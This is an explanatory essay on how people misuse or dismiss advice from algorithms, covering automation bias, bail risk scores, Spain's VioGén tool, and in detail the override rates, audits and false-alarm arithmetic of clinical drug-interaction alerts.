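# Why People Ignore Advice from Algorithms: Drug Alerts, Risk Scores in Court and Algorithm Aversion

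## Advisory algorithms and the two ways of misusing them

An advisory algorithm is a computer system that gives a warning, a score or a recommendation but leaves the decision to a person. When a doctor prescribes a drug, hospital software checks it against the patient's other medicines and shows an alert if two of them clash. The doctor can then drop the drug, or give a reason and prescribe it anyway. At bail hearings, courts use programs that turn facts about the defendant into a score for the chance that he will miss court or commit another offence. The judge sees the score but does not have to follow it. An override is a decision that goes against the warning or recommendation, even if the person dismissed it without reading it.

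Having a person review an algorithm's output is appealing because someone remains answerable for the decision. Spatola (2026) observed in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that this kind of review, known as a "human in the loop", is quickly becoming the default safeguard for AI in government in the United States. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveys 41 such policies and objects that they assume people can oversee an algorithm effectively, which still needs to be shown. People can fail at this oversight either by following wrong advice or by dismissing correct advice.

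### The drift thesis

The common worry is about the first failure. According to the drift thesis, systems introduced as advisory come to make the decisions in practice because people stop questioning them. The strongest version of the argument starts with a caseworker who has a full queue and gets recommendations that are nearly always right. Checking one properly takes time and almost never turns up an error, so on any given day it is reasonable to skip the check. Approving also takes one keypress, while disagreeing requires a written explanation. After some months, approving is a habit, and she has lost so much practice with the underlying rules that she could not spot a bad recommendation even if she looked. She still signs each file, but she no longer checks the recommendations, and the decisions have in effect been automated without anyone choosing to automate them.

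In *Technological Due Process*, Citron (2008) made a legal version of this argument, based on the failures of public-benefits software in Colorado, California and Texas. Eligibility workers there reviewed and finalised the software's output, but vast numbers of wrong decisions still went through. Between September 2004 and April 2007, programmers put more than nine hundred incorrect rules into Colorado's system. One of them denied Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to patients with breast or cervical cancer based on limits that were not in any law. Citron concluded that the human tendency to trust computers "effectively turns a computer program's suggested answer into a trusted final decision". She expected the line between reviewed and fully automated systems to fade as rules became more complex and workers lost the skill to check them.

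But Citron also records that eligibility workers in Colorado used fictitious data to get round the system's errors, and that officials published 5,943 pages of workarounds. The workers had noticed the errors but had no way to correct them, which is a different problem from misplaced trust.

The psychological part of the argument concerns automation bias, which means following automated advice that is wrong, or failing to act because the system gave no warning. Psychologists first identified it in cockpit crews, according to *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (2023). The definition still widely used, by Mosier and Skitka in 1996, describes people using automated cues as a shortcut instead of looking for information themselves. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, clinicians are least likely to catch an error when the system has generally been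 reliable, when they are handling several tasks, and when their shift is nearly over. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds the loss of skill, and concludes that the work of oversight erodes the abilities it requires.

Automation bias is easy to produce in an experiment. *Augmentation or erosion* describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside ratings that the readers believed came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were all correct, to build the readers' trust in the product. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggested rating was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced readers, the share fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

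Training does not seem to cure it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial in Pakistan in 2025 with 44 physicians, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations or leave them alone. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning against 84.9% in the other, a gap of 14 points after adjustment. Nobody made them look at the advice, but about 70% did, as NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* notes. (The model was GPT-4o, by now an old one, but since the errors were deliberate its age hardly matters.)

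These are one-off exercises with invented advice or planted errors. They show that people follow bad advice, but they cannot show what happens to the same people after five years of using a real system.

Police in Spain seem to accept an algorithm's advice too readily. Officers ask women who report domestic violence a series of questions, and a program called VioGén uses the answers to score the risk of further attacks. The police train officers to overrule the score when the evidence calls for it, but they accept it about 95% of the time, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024). In a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom the program had assessed, 55 had scores of negligible or low risk. The Spanish government announced a major overhaul of the system in January 2025, according to The New York Times's *Spain overhauls domestic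 violence system after criticism* (2025).

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the European Union's highest court (the CJEU) accepted something close to the drift thesis. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German agency that supplies banks with credit scores. The court treated the score itself as a decision, even though the bank decides whether to lend and the score appears to be only advice. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the court relied on the German court's account that banks draw "strongly" on the scores and that a poor one leads to refusal in almost all cases.

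### Misuse and disuse

People also ignore machines that are right. In 1997 Parasuraman, a psychologist, and Riley, an engineer at Honeywell, named both failures. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which leads people to monitor it poorly or make biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation, often caused by false alarms. Parasuraman and Riley traced many of those false alarms to designers who set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. They used a third term, abuse, for automating a job without regard for the people who still have to work with the machine, and they thought this could lead operators to both misuse and disuse.

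Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, give an example of overreliance on automation and one of its rejection. The automated navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit. Overreliance may be better known because a ship running aground prompts an official investigation, while rejecting a good controller only leaves a mill making paper less well than it could.

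Under-use, or disuse, means giving an algorithm's advice less weight than its accuracy justifies. A forecaster who rejects an algorithm's much better estimate is under-using it, and so is one who moves only a little way towards it. Under-use need not involve hostility to machines, although experiments published in 2015 made one hostile form, algorithm aversion, well known.

### Why an override rate is not an error rate

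Advice can be right or wrong, and a person can follow it or override it. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) name the four combinations.

| | Person follows the advice | Person overrides the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Correct adherence | Wrong override |
| **Advice is wrong** | Wrong adherence | Correct override |

Misuse produces wrong adherence, and disuse produces wrong overrides. The table also applies when software gives no warning. If prescribing software checks a drug and shows no alert, it is in effect advising that the drug is safe, so a doctor who prescribes a dangerous drug because no alert appeared has followed wrong advice. But the table shows only outcomes, not the reasons for them. Someone who agrees with a wrong recommendation may have reached the same answer alone, which is why Raees and Papangelis (2026), in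 *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, warn against using agreement with an AI as a measure of reliance on it.

Schoeffer and colleagues give an example with ten decisions, scaled up here to 100. The advice is right in 70 of these yes-or-no cases and wrong in 30. Four reviewers each override 30 recommendations.

| Reviewer | Correct overrides | Wrong overrides | Correct decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
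| Spots every error | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| Right in half of the overrides | 15 | 15 | 70 |
| Overrides at random | 9 | 21 | 58 |
| Overrides only good advice | 0 | 30 | 40 |

All four reviewers have an override rate of 30%, but one has perfect judgment and another does worse than a coin flip. Each correct override adds one correct decision to the algorithm's 70, and each wrong override removes one. A reviewer with *c* correct overrides out of 30 therefore makes 70 + *c* − (30 − *c*), or 40 + 2*c*, correct decisions, and improves on the algorithm only if more than half of the overrides are correct. A clerk who signs everything unread gets 70 right, 12 more than the reviewer who overrides at random.

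Some override rates are high enough to show that people are doing worse than the algorithm would alone. If the advice is right 70% of the time, anyone who overrides more than 60% of it must be right less often than the algorithm, however good their judgment. If the advice is right 90% of the time, the limit is 20%. This rule applies only when the advice is better than chance. When nine in ten alerts are false, a perfect reviewer overrides 90% of them. The calculation also works only for yes-or-no decisions, because a doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis still has to find the right one.

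Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, turn this into a general measure. They count reliance only in cases where the person's own answer differs from the algorithm's. The reliance level is the probability, within those cases, that the person goes with the algorithm. They then compare three scores:

- *R*, the expected score of a perfectly rational person with all the same information
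- *R*ᵐ, the best score that anyone could get while following the algorithm exactly as often as the real person does
- *B*, the score that the real person gets

The gap *R* − *R*ᵐ is the loss from following the advice too often or too seldom. The gap *R*ᵐ − *B* is the loss from following it in the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss. They divide both by the most that combining person and algorithm could add over the better of the two alone, so that different experiments are comparable. The four reviewers in the table override equally often and differ only in their discrimination loss.

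The definition also weakens the Spanish figure as evidence. The 95% includes any case in which the officer would have given the woman the same rating without VioGén. To find out how much the program determines the ratings, researchers would have to record officers' own ratings before showing them VioGén's, then look at the cases where the two differ.

How often people follow advice can change without any change in how well they judge it. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some participants could see the AI's separate conclusions from the photographs and the specifications. When the two conclusions matched, people followed the advice more. But the researchers had chosen the cars so that the advice was equally likely to be right whether or not the conclusions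 matched, and people became no better at catching its errors.

### What would count against the drift thesis

Drift happens over time, so the thesis can be tested. If people stop questioning advice as they get used to it, they should override it less often over years of use. The thesis is wrong about any system that long-time users still regularly override. Two of its most natural examples count against it, since clinicians dismiss most drug-interaction alerts and judges keep departing from risk scores. It may still be right about other systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable for the result.

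Frequent overrides don't prove that oversight is good, though. The drift thesis conflates two claims, that the advice becomes the decision and that people stop checking it. A doctor who has learned to dismiss every alert unread has stopped checking, but the advice has not become the decision.

The same people can trust an algorithm too much in some cases and too little in others. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) gave 120 senior medical students nine simulated prescribing tasks each, with one dangerous prescription hidden in every task. They told the students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and gave them easy access to a drug reference. Without alert software, the students missed the dangerous prescription in 49.1% of tasks. When the software was running but failed to flag it, they missed it in 77.8%. When a false alert appeared on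 a safe drug, they left the drug out 64.3% of the time. Yet in 8.3% of the tasks with correct alerts, students overrode the alert and prescribed the dangerous drug. Trusting the alerts too much was a much bigger problem here than trusting them too little, but the participants were students seeing a few alerts in an unfamiliar system, not doctors who had been closing alerts all day.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), by contrast, found that quiz teams playing with two AI helpers rejected good advice more often than they followed bad advice. They passed up correct help in 3.9% of the cases where it could have saved them, and gave up a correct answer on an AI's advice in 1.7%. Strong teams tended to under-use the AIs and weak teams to over-use them, but the error rates also depended heavily on which answers the AIs backed. When one AI backed a team's wrong answer, the rate of missed help rose to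 64.5%. When both AIs agreed on a wrong answer, teams abandoned a correct one of their own more than 10% of the time. Both errors came from the same habit of choosing the answer with more support.

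## How drug-interaction alerts work and how often they are dismissed

Drug-interaction alerts are a good test of the drift thesis because doctors have worked with them for so long. Researchers were already counting overrides in 2002, and hospitals on several continents have published figures since.

### From prescription to pop-up

A doctor might prescribe amlodipine for high blood pressure to a patient who already takes simvastatin to lower cholesterol. Amlodipine can raise the level of simvastatin in the blood, and too much simvastatin can damage the muscles. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) studied alerts at 36 primary care practices affiliated with two Boston hospitals. Amlodipine and simvastatin were the most common pair among the overridden alerts they audited.

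When the doctor enters the prescription, the software compares amlodipine with each drug on the patient's list of current medicines. It looks up every pair in a set of about 5,000 rules. The practices' parent organisation, Partners HealthCare, took these rules from commercial databases such as First DataBank, and a committee of its own reviewed them and pruned them over the years to reduce false alarms. Each rule has a severity level, which determines how much the alert gets in the doctor's way:

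- Level 1 is for life-threatening interactions. The doctor cannot continue without stopping one of the drugs.
- Level 2 is for interactions likely to cause serious injury. A window interrupts the doctor, who must either cancel the order or override the alert.
- Level 3 is for less serious interactions. A notice appears on the screen but does not interrupt.

Amlodipine with simvastatin was at Level 2. The alert window shows the type of interaction and often a recommendation, such as avoiding the combination. To override the alert, the doctor has to pick a reason from a short list: she will monitor the patient as recommended, she will adjust the dose, the patient has already tolerated the combination, there is no reasonable alternative, or "other". She can also order a follow-up blood test there before the prescription goes through.

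Some other hospitals make the reason for an override optional. Level 1 alerts are hard stops, which block the action until the user changes it or obtains permission. Hard stops are rare in practice, even for severe interactions, according to Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*. Doctors therefore make the final decision nearly everywhere.

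### What the lookup leaves out

A typical rule contains little more than a pair of drug names. Most systems raise an alert whenever both names appear and take little or no account of the patient, as Chou, Boyce and colleagues (2021) explain in *Designing and evaluating contextualized drug–drug interaction algorithms*. With simvastatin, for example, the risk depends on the dose, but the alert appears even when a patient's dose is well below the limit that guidelines set for the combination.

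Alerts also often fail to take laboratory results into account. Potassium supplements and certain diuretics can together raise a patient's blood potassium too high, but a doctor who has just seen a normal result has much less reason to worry. In a project described by Chou and colleagues, Muylle and colleagues limited these alerts to patients with a recent reading of at least 5 millimoles per litre. Interruptions fell by 92.8%, with no statistically significant effect on the rate of high potassium.

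How a drug is taken also matters. Eye drops of timolol, a beta-blocker, deliver a much smaller dose to the rest of the body than a tablet does. Timing matters as well. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* (2022) describes a hospital whose software raised an alert when doctors prescribed two anticoagulants, drugs that prevent blood clots, within 14 days of each other, although many of those patients had never taken the two together. A patient may also have taken an interacting pair of drugs for years without trouble. Wright and colleagues call this an important sign of safety, though not a guarantee, and say it is hard to establish because records often lack past medicines.

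To find out how much these omissions matter, Chou and colleagues wrote fuller rules for eight frequently overridden combinations and ran them on three months of records from a hospital in Arizona. The new rules could have cut interruptions by more than half, and nearly eliminated them for two of the combinations. Because the researchers used old records, no doctor worked with the new alerts, and the test could not measure whether patients would have been as safe.

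The severity levels are less consistent than they look. Shareef, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy*, checked 130 prescriptions from a hospital in the United Arab Emirates against three reference databases. Together the databases listed 1,143 interacting pairs, but only 107 appeared in all three, and about 70% appeared in just one. Of those 107, Micromedex rated 61% as major, Drugs.com 22% and Lexicomp 16%. The combination of the blood thinner apixaban and the painkiller diclofenac was rated major in one database, moderate in another and minor in the third. A doctor might therefore get an urgent warning about this pair at one hospital and no warning at another.

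### How often clinicians override

They override most alerts. Villa Zapata, Subbian and colleagues (2022), in *Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, gathered 34 studies and found override rates between 55% and 98%. Two later reviews pooled the results of many studies into a single figure:

- Felisberto and colleagues (2024), in *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems*, analysed 16 studies and got 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of 85% to 95%.
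- O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reviewed 44 studies and got 79.8%, with an interval of 73.0% to 86.7%.

Neither average is a reliable guide to the rate at a particular hospital. In the 2024 analysis, the I² statistic, which estimates the share of variation between studies that is not due to chance, was 100%. The studies measured very different situations. Still, the lowest override rate in either the 2022 or the 2025 review was about 55%, so even in the study with that rate, doctors overrode more alerts than they accepted.

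Wright and colleagues collected the largest single dataset, 3.1 million interaction alerts shown during 2016 at ten sites in the United States. Clinicians overrode 91% of them. The rate ranged from 65% to 95% by site, and one site produced nearly half of all the alerts, so its 93% rate heavily influences the overall rate.

Override rates show no sign of falling over time. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that doctors at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, overrode 92% of 7,098 alerts in 2020, and noted that rates have stayed high for twenty years. *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* (2026) reports an override rate of 98% for 850,672 medication alerts of all kinds in 2023. These figures come from different hospitals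 with different software, and nobody followed the same doctors through their careers. But if doctors were generally becoming more likely to follow alerts, override rates should have fallen noticeably over two decades.

### Why the rates differ

Doctors often dismiss even alerts labeled severe. At the hospital with the 14-day rule, they initially accepted only 11.8% of alerts for very severe interactions. In a study by Edrees and colleagues, cited by Chou and colleagues, clinicians at a large academic health system overrode 87.3% of high-priority alerts. Doctors may have good reason to distrust the severity label, since the databases disagree so much about which interactions are severe. The Boston practices, which had spent years pruning their rules, had a lower override rate of about 60%. This suggests that choosing which alerts may interrupt doctors matters more than how the alerts are labeled.

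Override rates in the studies Villa Zapata and colleagues list range from 55% to 98% in the United States and from 57% to 95% elsewhere, so country explains little of the variation. Whether the setting is a hospital ward or an outpatient clinic does not explain much either. In the studies that covered only one of the two, rates range from 64% to 98% for inpatients and from 55% to 95% for outpatients. The department can matter a great deal, though. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) lists a Korean study in which emergency doctors overrode 94% of interaction alerts and doctors on general wards overrode 57%.

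Some of the variation in override rates comes from how alerts are counted. Suppose a doctor sees alerts for ten drug pairs and accepts five. The five prescriptions she cancels cause no more alerts, but the five she keeps can set off the same alert at each renewal. After four renewals, she could have overridden 25 of 30 alerts (83%), even though she followed half of the advice. Counting pop-ups instead of decisions therefore overstates how often doctors reject advice, especially for patients on long-term treatment.

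Logs can also record overrides as acceptances. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support System* (2022) counted an identical order for the same patient within 48 hours as an override, because many physicians who had apparently accepted an alert later entered the same prescription again.

For *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*, Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018) watched prescribers on three cardiology wards of an English hospital instead of using logs. The prescribers overrode 69% of 199 medication alerts. The sample is small, and people may behave better when a researcher is watching them.

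Even the same alerts can yield different dismissal rates. Villa Zapata and colleagues list two studies of 24,849 alerts in Massachusetts over 36 months, almost certainly the same alerts. A 2015 study gives a rate of 55%, the bottom of their range, while Slight and colleagues' study gives 60%. The list also gives 96% for the Edrees study, while Chou and colleagues give 87.3%. Either the researchers counted differently or someone made a mistake, and in both cases a difference of a few percentage points between two hospitals means very little.

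### The reasons doctors give

A doctor can follow an alert's advice and still be logged as overriding it. This happens when the alert recommends monitoring and she prescribes the drug and orders the blood test.

The recorded reasons make this sound very common. Wright and colleagues sorted the reasons for about two million overrides into twelve categories. The biggest were:

| Recorded reason | Share of overrides with a reason |
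|---|---|
| Will monitor or take precautions | 40% |
| Not clinically significant | 20% |
| Benefit outweighs risk | 18% |
| Patient tolerated it previously | 6% |
| Dose adjusted | 5% |
| Reason unrelated to drug interactions | 4% |

Two thirds of these entries come from a single site that required a reason for every override, so the shares mostly reflect that site. In Medina, doctors chose monitoring as the reason for 33% of overrides, a dose adjustment for 27% and earlier tolerance for 26%, and gave no reason for 13%. By contrast, *Reasons provided by prescribers when overriding drug–drug interaction alerts* (Grizzle, Mahmood and Ko, 2007) found that 53% of providers offered no clinical justification.

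The reason recorded for dismissing an alert is weak evidence of what the doctor was thinking. The ten American sites offered from 3 to 100 options, and half of the 177 distinct reasons had nothing to do with drug interactions. A doctor could dismiss an interaction warning by selecting "Patient is NOT pregnant". Wright and colleagues suspect that many users pick the top item or a random one to get on with the order. When earlier systems required users to explain in their own words, they often typed a space or random characters.

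Slight and colleagues checked whether doctors did what they had promised. They set a deadline for each test, such as three weeks for the clotting test that patients on warfarin need, and then searched the medical records. Of 121 otherwise acceptable overrides where the doctor had chosen "will monitor as recommended", only 43 (35.5%) led to the monitoring. Doctors who promised to adjust the dose did so more often, in 21 of 35 cases. If the same rates held at Wright and colleagues' sites, doctors would have used the advice in about one in six of the overrides with a reason. That is a rough guess, because Slight and colleagues had picked the doctors who overrode most often.

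Forgetting probably explains some of the cases in which doctors promised a precaution and didn't take it. Only five of the ten American sites offered such a promise as a reason for dismissing an alert. Only one site let doctors act on any of the precautions from the alert itself, and only for a small number of interactions. Otherwise, doctors had to order the test separately.

### Whether the overrides were justified

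To find out whether doctors were right to dismiss the alerts, researchers have experts review a sample of overrides. Usually a group of physicians and pharmacists writes criteria for each type of alert, based on guidelines and experience, and revises them until everyone agrees. One or two reviewers, most often pharmacists, then apply the criteria to the patients' records. Researchers call an override appropriate if the reviewers judge it clinically justified.

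Slight and colleagues randomly selected eight overrides from each of the 62 providers with the highest override rates. They counted an override as inappropriate if the drug combination put the patient at serious risk, for example of a sharp fall in blood pressure. They automatically counted overrides involving eye drops, ear drops and creams as appropriate. In total, they judged 68.2% of the 496 overrides appropriate.

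Other audits cover more types of alert. Poly and colleagues include an outpatient audit in which Nanji and colleagues found 53% of 600 overrides appropriate. In *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients*, Nanji, Seger and colleagues (2018) found about 60% of overrides appropriate at a 793-bed teaching hospital. Poly and colleagues also list two audits by Wong and colleagues in the intensive care units of a Boston hospital. In the later one, 81.6% of 2,448 overrides were appropriate.

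The overall figures hide large differences between types of alert. The table gives the percentage of overrides that the reviewers considered appropriate.

| Type of alert | Outpatients, 2009–2011 | Inpatients, 2009–2012 | Intensive care, 2009–2011 | Intensive care, 2016–2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug interaction | 12 | 62 | 84 | 82 |
| Allergy | 92 | 96.5 | 94 | 83 |
| Duplicate drug | 82 | 98 | – | – |
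| Kidney function | 12 | 2 | 27 | 87.5 |
| Patient's age | 39 | 26 | 57 | 14 |

Doctors were nearly always right to dismiss allergy and duplicate-drug alerts, but usually wrong to dismiss kidney alerts. Many allergy alerts appear because a patient once reacted to a tablet containing two drugs, and the software then flags the harmless one. In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, Cho, Slight and colleagues (2014) similarly found that doctors overrode 78.2% of kidney alerts, and that only 29.4% of the 289 overrides they audited were appropriate.

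Appropriateness rates depend on the alerts as much as on the people responding to them, which probably explains the exception in the kidney row. In 2009–2011 the intensive care units used home-grown software with kidney alerts that the hospital had tailored to be specific. By 2016 the hospital had switched to a commercial system, which also raised alerts for potassium and magnesium given to correct a patient's blood levels. The share of overrides that were appropriate rose from 27% to 87.5%, most likely because the doctors now had many more worthless alerts to dismiss.

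The 14% for age-related alerts in the same column is based on only 21 overrides. Doctors accepted nearly all of these alerts.

The evidence conflicts on whether clinicians are right to override alerts for the most serious interactions. In the Edrees study, clinicians overrode 87.3% of high-priority alerts, and only 45.4% of the audited overrides were appropriate. If the audited overrides were typical, clinicians wrongly dismissed nearly half of all high-priority alerts. But at the hospital with the 14-day rule, pharmacists checked the prescriptions that had set off very severe alerts and recommended a change for only 3.2%. *Overall performance* takes this as evidence that most of the overrides were justified. However, the pharmacists themselves overrode more than 90% of alerts of the two most frequent types, so they may have picked up the doctors' habit of dismissing alerts.

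### How much depends on the criteria

Estimates of how often overrides are appropriate vary so widely across studies that they are hard to use. O'Sullivan and colleagues put inappropriate overrides at 3.2% to over 90%. Poly and colleagues put appropriate overrides of interaction alerts at 0% to 95%, although the highest figure in their table is 84%. The 0% comes from an intensive care study that, according to Villa Zapata and colleagues' list, had only 15 overridden interaction alerts.

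The hardest results to reconcile come from two of the Boston audits. Slight and colleagues judged 68.2% of interaction overrides appropriate, while Poly and colleagues' table lists 12% for Nanji and colleagues' outpatient audit. Both audits covered outpatients from January 2009 to December 2011, both had an override rate of 60.2%, and the two teams shared members, so the overrides appear to come from the same pool. Sampling probably doesn't explain the gap, since one would expect the heaviest overriders to have a lower share of appropriate overrides, and theirs was far higher.

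Different criteria could account for much of the gap. If Slight and colleagues had also required doctors to carry out the action they had promised, only 214 of their 496 overrides (43%) would have counted as justified. That is still far above 12%, and an error in the table is also possible. Either way, whether most interaction overrides are judged justified depends heavily on the reviewers' criteria.

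Agreement between reviewers does not solve this problem, because the reviewers in each study were applying the same written rules, which they had often helped to write. Researchers measure agreement with kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. In Poly and colleagues' review it ranged from 0.79 to 0.97, which is excellent, but a high kappa shows only that reviewers applied the rules alike. The two Boston audits had kappas of 0.84 and 0.89, despite their very different results. Reviewers also settled their remaining disagreements by discussion or by asking a third expert, so readers cannot tell from the published percentages which cases were hard.

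Hindsight can also distort reviewers' judgments. They have the patient's whole record, as much time as they need, and often knowledge of what happened next, while the doctor had a few seconds and a patient in the room. Knowing the outcome can make a risky prescription look sensible if the patient came to no harm, or a reasonable one look careless if the patient did. Reviewers can also lack information. Doctors in Slight and colleagues' sample gave "other" as their reason 80 times without explaining it. The reviewers found a plausible reason in the notes for 70 of these, but they could not have found a reason that the doctor never wrote down.

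The audits also leave out the alerts that doctors accepted. Some of those must have been false too, so the audits miss cases where a doctor wrongly gave up a useful drug because of an alert. The 2022 study with the 48-hour rule sampled both accepted and overridden alerts, from 20 types that doctors frequently overrode, and found only 7.3% of 382 alerts clinically relevant.

The audits also cannot show whether anyone read the alerts. Most of the interaction alerts in intensive care were not worth acting on, so reviewers using the same criteria would have found most overrides appropriate even if the doctors had closed every alert without reading it.

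## Why frequent false alarms lead people to dismiss true ones

Doctors who dismiss nine alerts in ten may be ignoring good advice, or they may have learned that few alerts are worth reading. When the danger is rare, most alerts are likely to be false even if the software is very good at spotting real problems.

### Why most alarms for a rare danger are false

Suppose the doctors at a hospital write 10,000 prescriptions, of which 20 would seriously harm the patient. The software flags 19 of those 20, which is excellent, but it also flags 10% of the 9,980 safe prescriptions. That makes 998 false alerts and 19 true ones, so only 1.9% of the alerts point to a real problem. This share is the alert's positive predictive value (PPV). It depends on the base rate *p* (how common the danger is), the detection rate *d* (the share of dangerous prescriptions that the software flags) and the false-alarm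 rate *f* (the share of safe ones that it flags):

PPV = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Halving the software's false-alarm rate would nearly double the PPV, to 3.7%, while catching all 20 dangerous prescriptions would raise it only to 2.0%. For half of the alerts to be true, the software could flag no more than 19 of the 9,980 safe prescriptions, a false-alarm rate of about 0.2%. The base rate matters just as much. If dangerous prescriptions were ten times as common, the same software would have a PPV of 16%.

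Real alerts can be this imprecise. In *Negligible impact of highly patient-specific decision support for potassium-increasing drug-drug interactions*, Beeler, Eschmann and colleagues (2019) studied drug pairs that can raise a patient's potassium dangerously. In one year, doctors in 14 units of the University Hospital Zurich prescribed 2,804 such pairs, and the software recorded 62 episodes of high potassium. Even if the drugs had caused every episode, an alert for every pair would have had a PPV of only 2.2%.

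### When an alert is worth reading

A rational reader attends to an alert only if the harm they can expect to avert outweighs the burden of attending to it. This means the PPV, the chance that the alert is real, must exceed the response threshold, which is that burden divided by the harm averted by attending to a real alert.

If 2% of alerts are real and each takes 15 seconds to check, a doctor has to check 50 alerts, on average, to find one real problem, which takes 12.5 minutes. Those minutes are clearly worthwhile to prevent a fatal bleed but probably not to prevent a mild stomach upset, so doctors should accept more false alarms when the danger is worse. A clinician at a Boston hospital made a similar point in an interview for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026).

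Doctors usually spend much less than 15 seconds on an alert. Elias, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System*, timed 1.2 million pop-ups at Duke University's hospitals and clinics. Clinicians closed 67% of inpatient alerts in under three seconds, and the median for patient-safety alerts was about five seconds. The researchers excluded drug-interaction alerts because they could not time them. At five seconds each, 50 alerts take just over four minutes, but five seconds is not long enough to look up a blood test.

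The total time was also small, with a median of 49 seconds a month for inpatient alerts. Elias and colleagues concluded that the interruption probably bothers doctors more than the lost time does. But the 5% of clinicians with the most alerts saw 41% of the alerts and spent about 13 minutes a month on them.

How much harm an alert prevents depends on what the doctor already knows. If she was going to order the blood test anyway, ignoring a true alert does no harm.

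### Three explanations for "alert fatigue"

Hospitals and researchers usually blame alert fatigue for high override rates, but they rarely define it. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews of alerts. Only one gave a working definition, and it used the number of alerts as a stand-in for fatigue. This assumes that more alerts mean more fatigue, which ought to be tested. Only three reviews reported how many overrides were appropriate.

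The term runs together at least three explanations, which make different predictions and call for different remedies.

| Explanation | Prediction | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Overload: there are too many alerts to consider properly | Doctors respond less to all alerts, useful ones included, when alerts or other work pile up | Fewer alerts or less work |
| Habituation: the same alert has appeared too often | Doctors respond less to an alert the longer they have seen it, even if it is as useful as ever | A new look, or retiring old alerts |
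| Reasonable distrust: alerts have seldom been useful | Doctors respond to each kind of alert according to how often it has been worth their time | A higher PPV |

Ray and colleagues point out that if fatigue explained why doctors override alerts, they should override all types at similar rates. In one study they cite, drug-interaction alerts had the highest share of inappropriate overrides but not the highest override rate. The doctors may instead have underrated interaction alerts in particular, perhaps because the alerts were poorly designed. If so, cutting the number of alerts would help little, and showing their severity more clearly might help more.

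One proposal is to measure alert fatigue as a lasting fall in appropriate responses from an earlier baseline. This is better than counting overrides, but it would be hard to use. Doctors who have been closing alerts for a decade have no baseline from before the fatigue began, and reviewers use very different criteria for an appropriate response.

### Testing the explanations

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested overload and habituation directly. They analyzed three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. The clinicians had received about 1.3 million reminders to do things such as give a vaccine, and 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies.

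Clinicians with more patients or visits were no less likely to accept alerts. But acceptance of reminders fell by 30% for each additional reminder per visit, and by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient within a year. The results for drug alerts were mostly inconclusive because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them, which left little room for a further fall.

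Clinicians overrode 99.9% of a drug alert's repeats for the same patient if they had overridden the first one, and 58.4% if they had accepted it. This pattern fits reasonable distrust at least as well as habituation, because a doctor who has already decided that a patient can safely take two drugs together learns nothing from seeing the same warning at the next renewal. Ancker and colleagues used repeats as a proxy for uninformative alerts because they could not review a million alerts by hand. They class uninformative alerts as a source of overload, so their study cannot cleanly separate overload from distrust.

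Ancker and colleagues also tested habituation more directly by looking at six newly introduced reminders. Acceptance peaked early and then dropped for only one, a flu-vaccine reminder, probably because more patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere as the season went on. Six reminders is a small sample, and these clinicians were already seeing thousands a year. In a study by Embi and Leonard that Ancker and colleagues cite, the response rate to an alert about recruiting patients for a clinical trial did fall, from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

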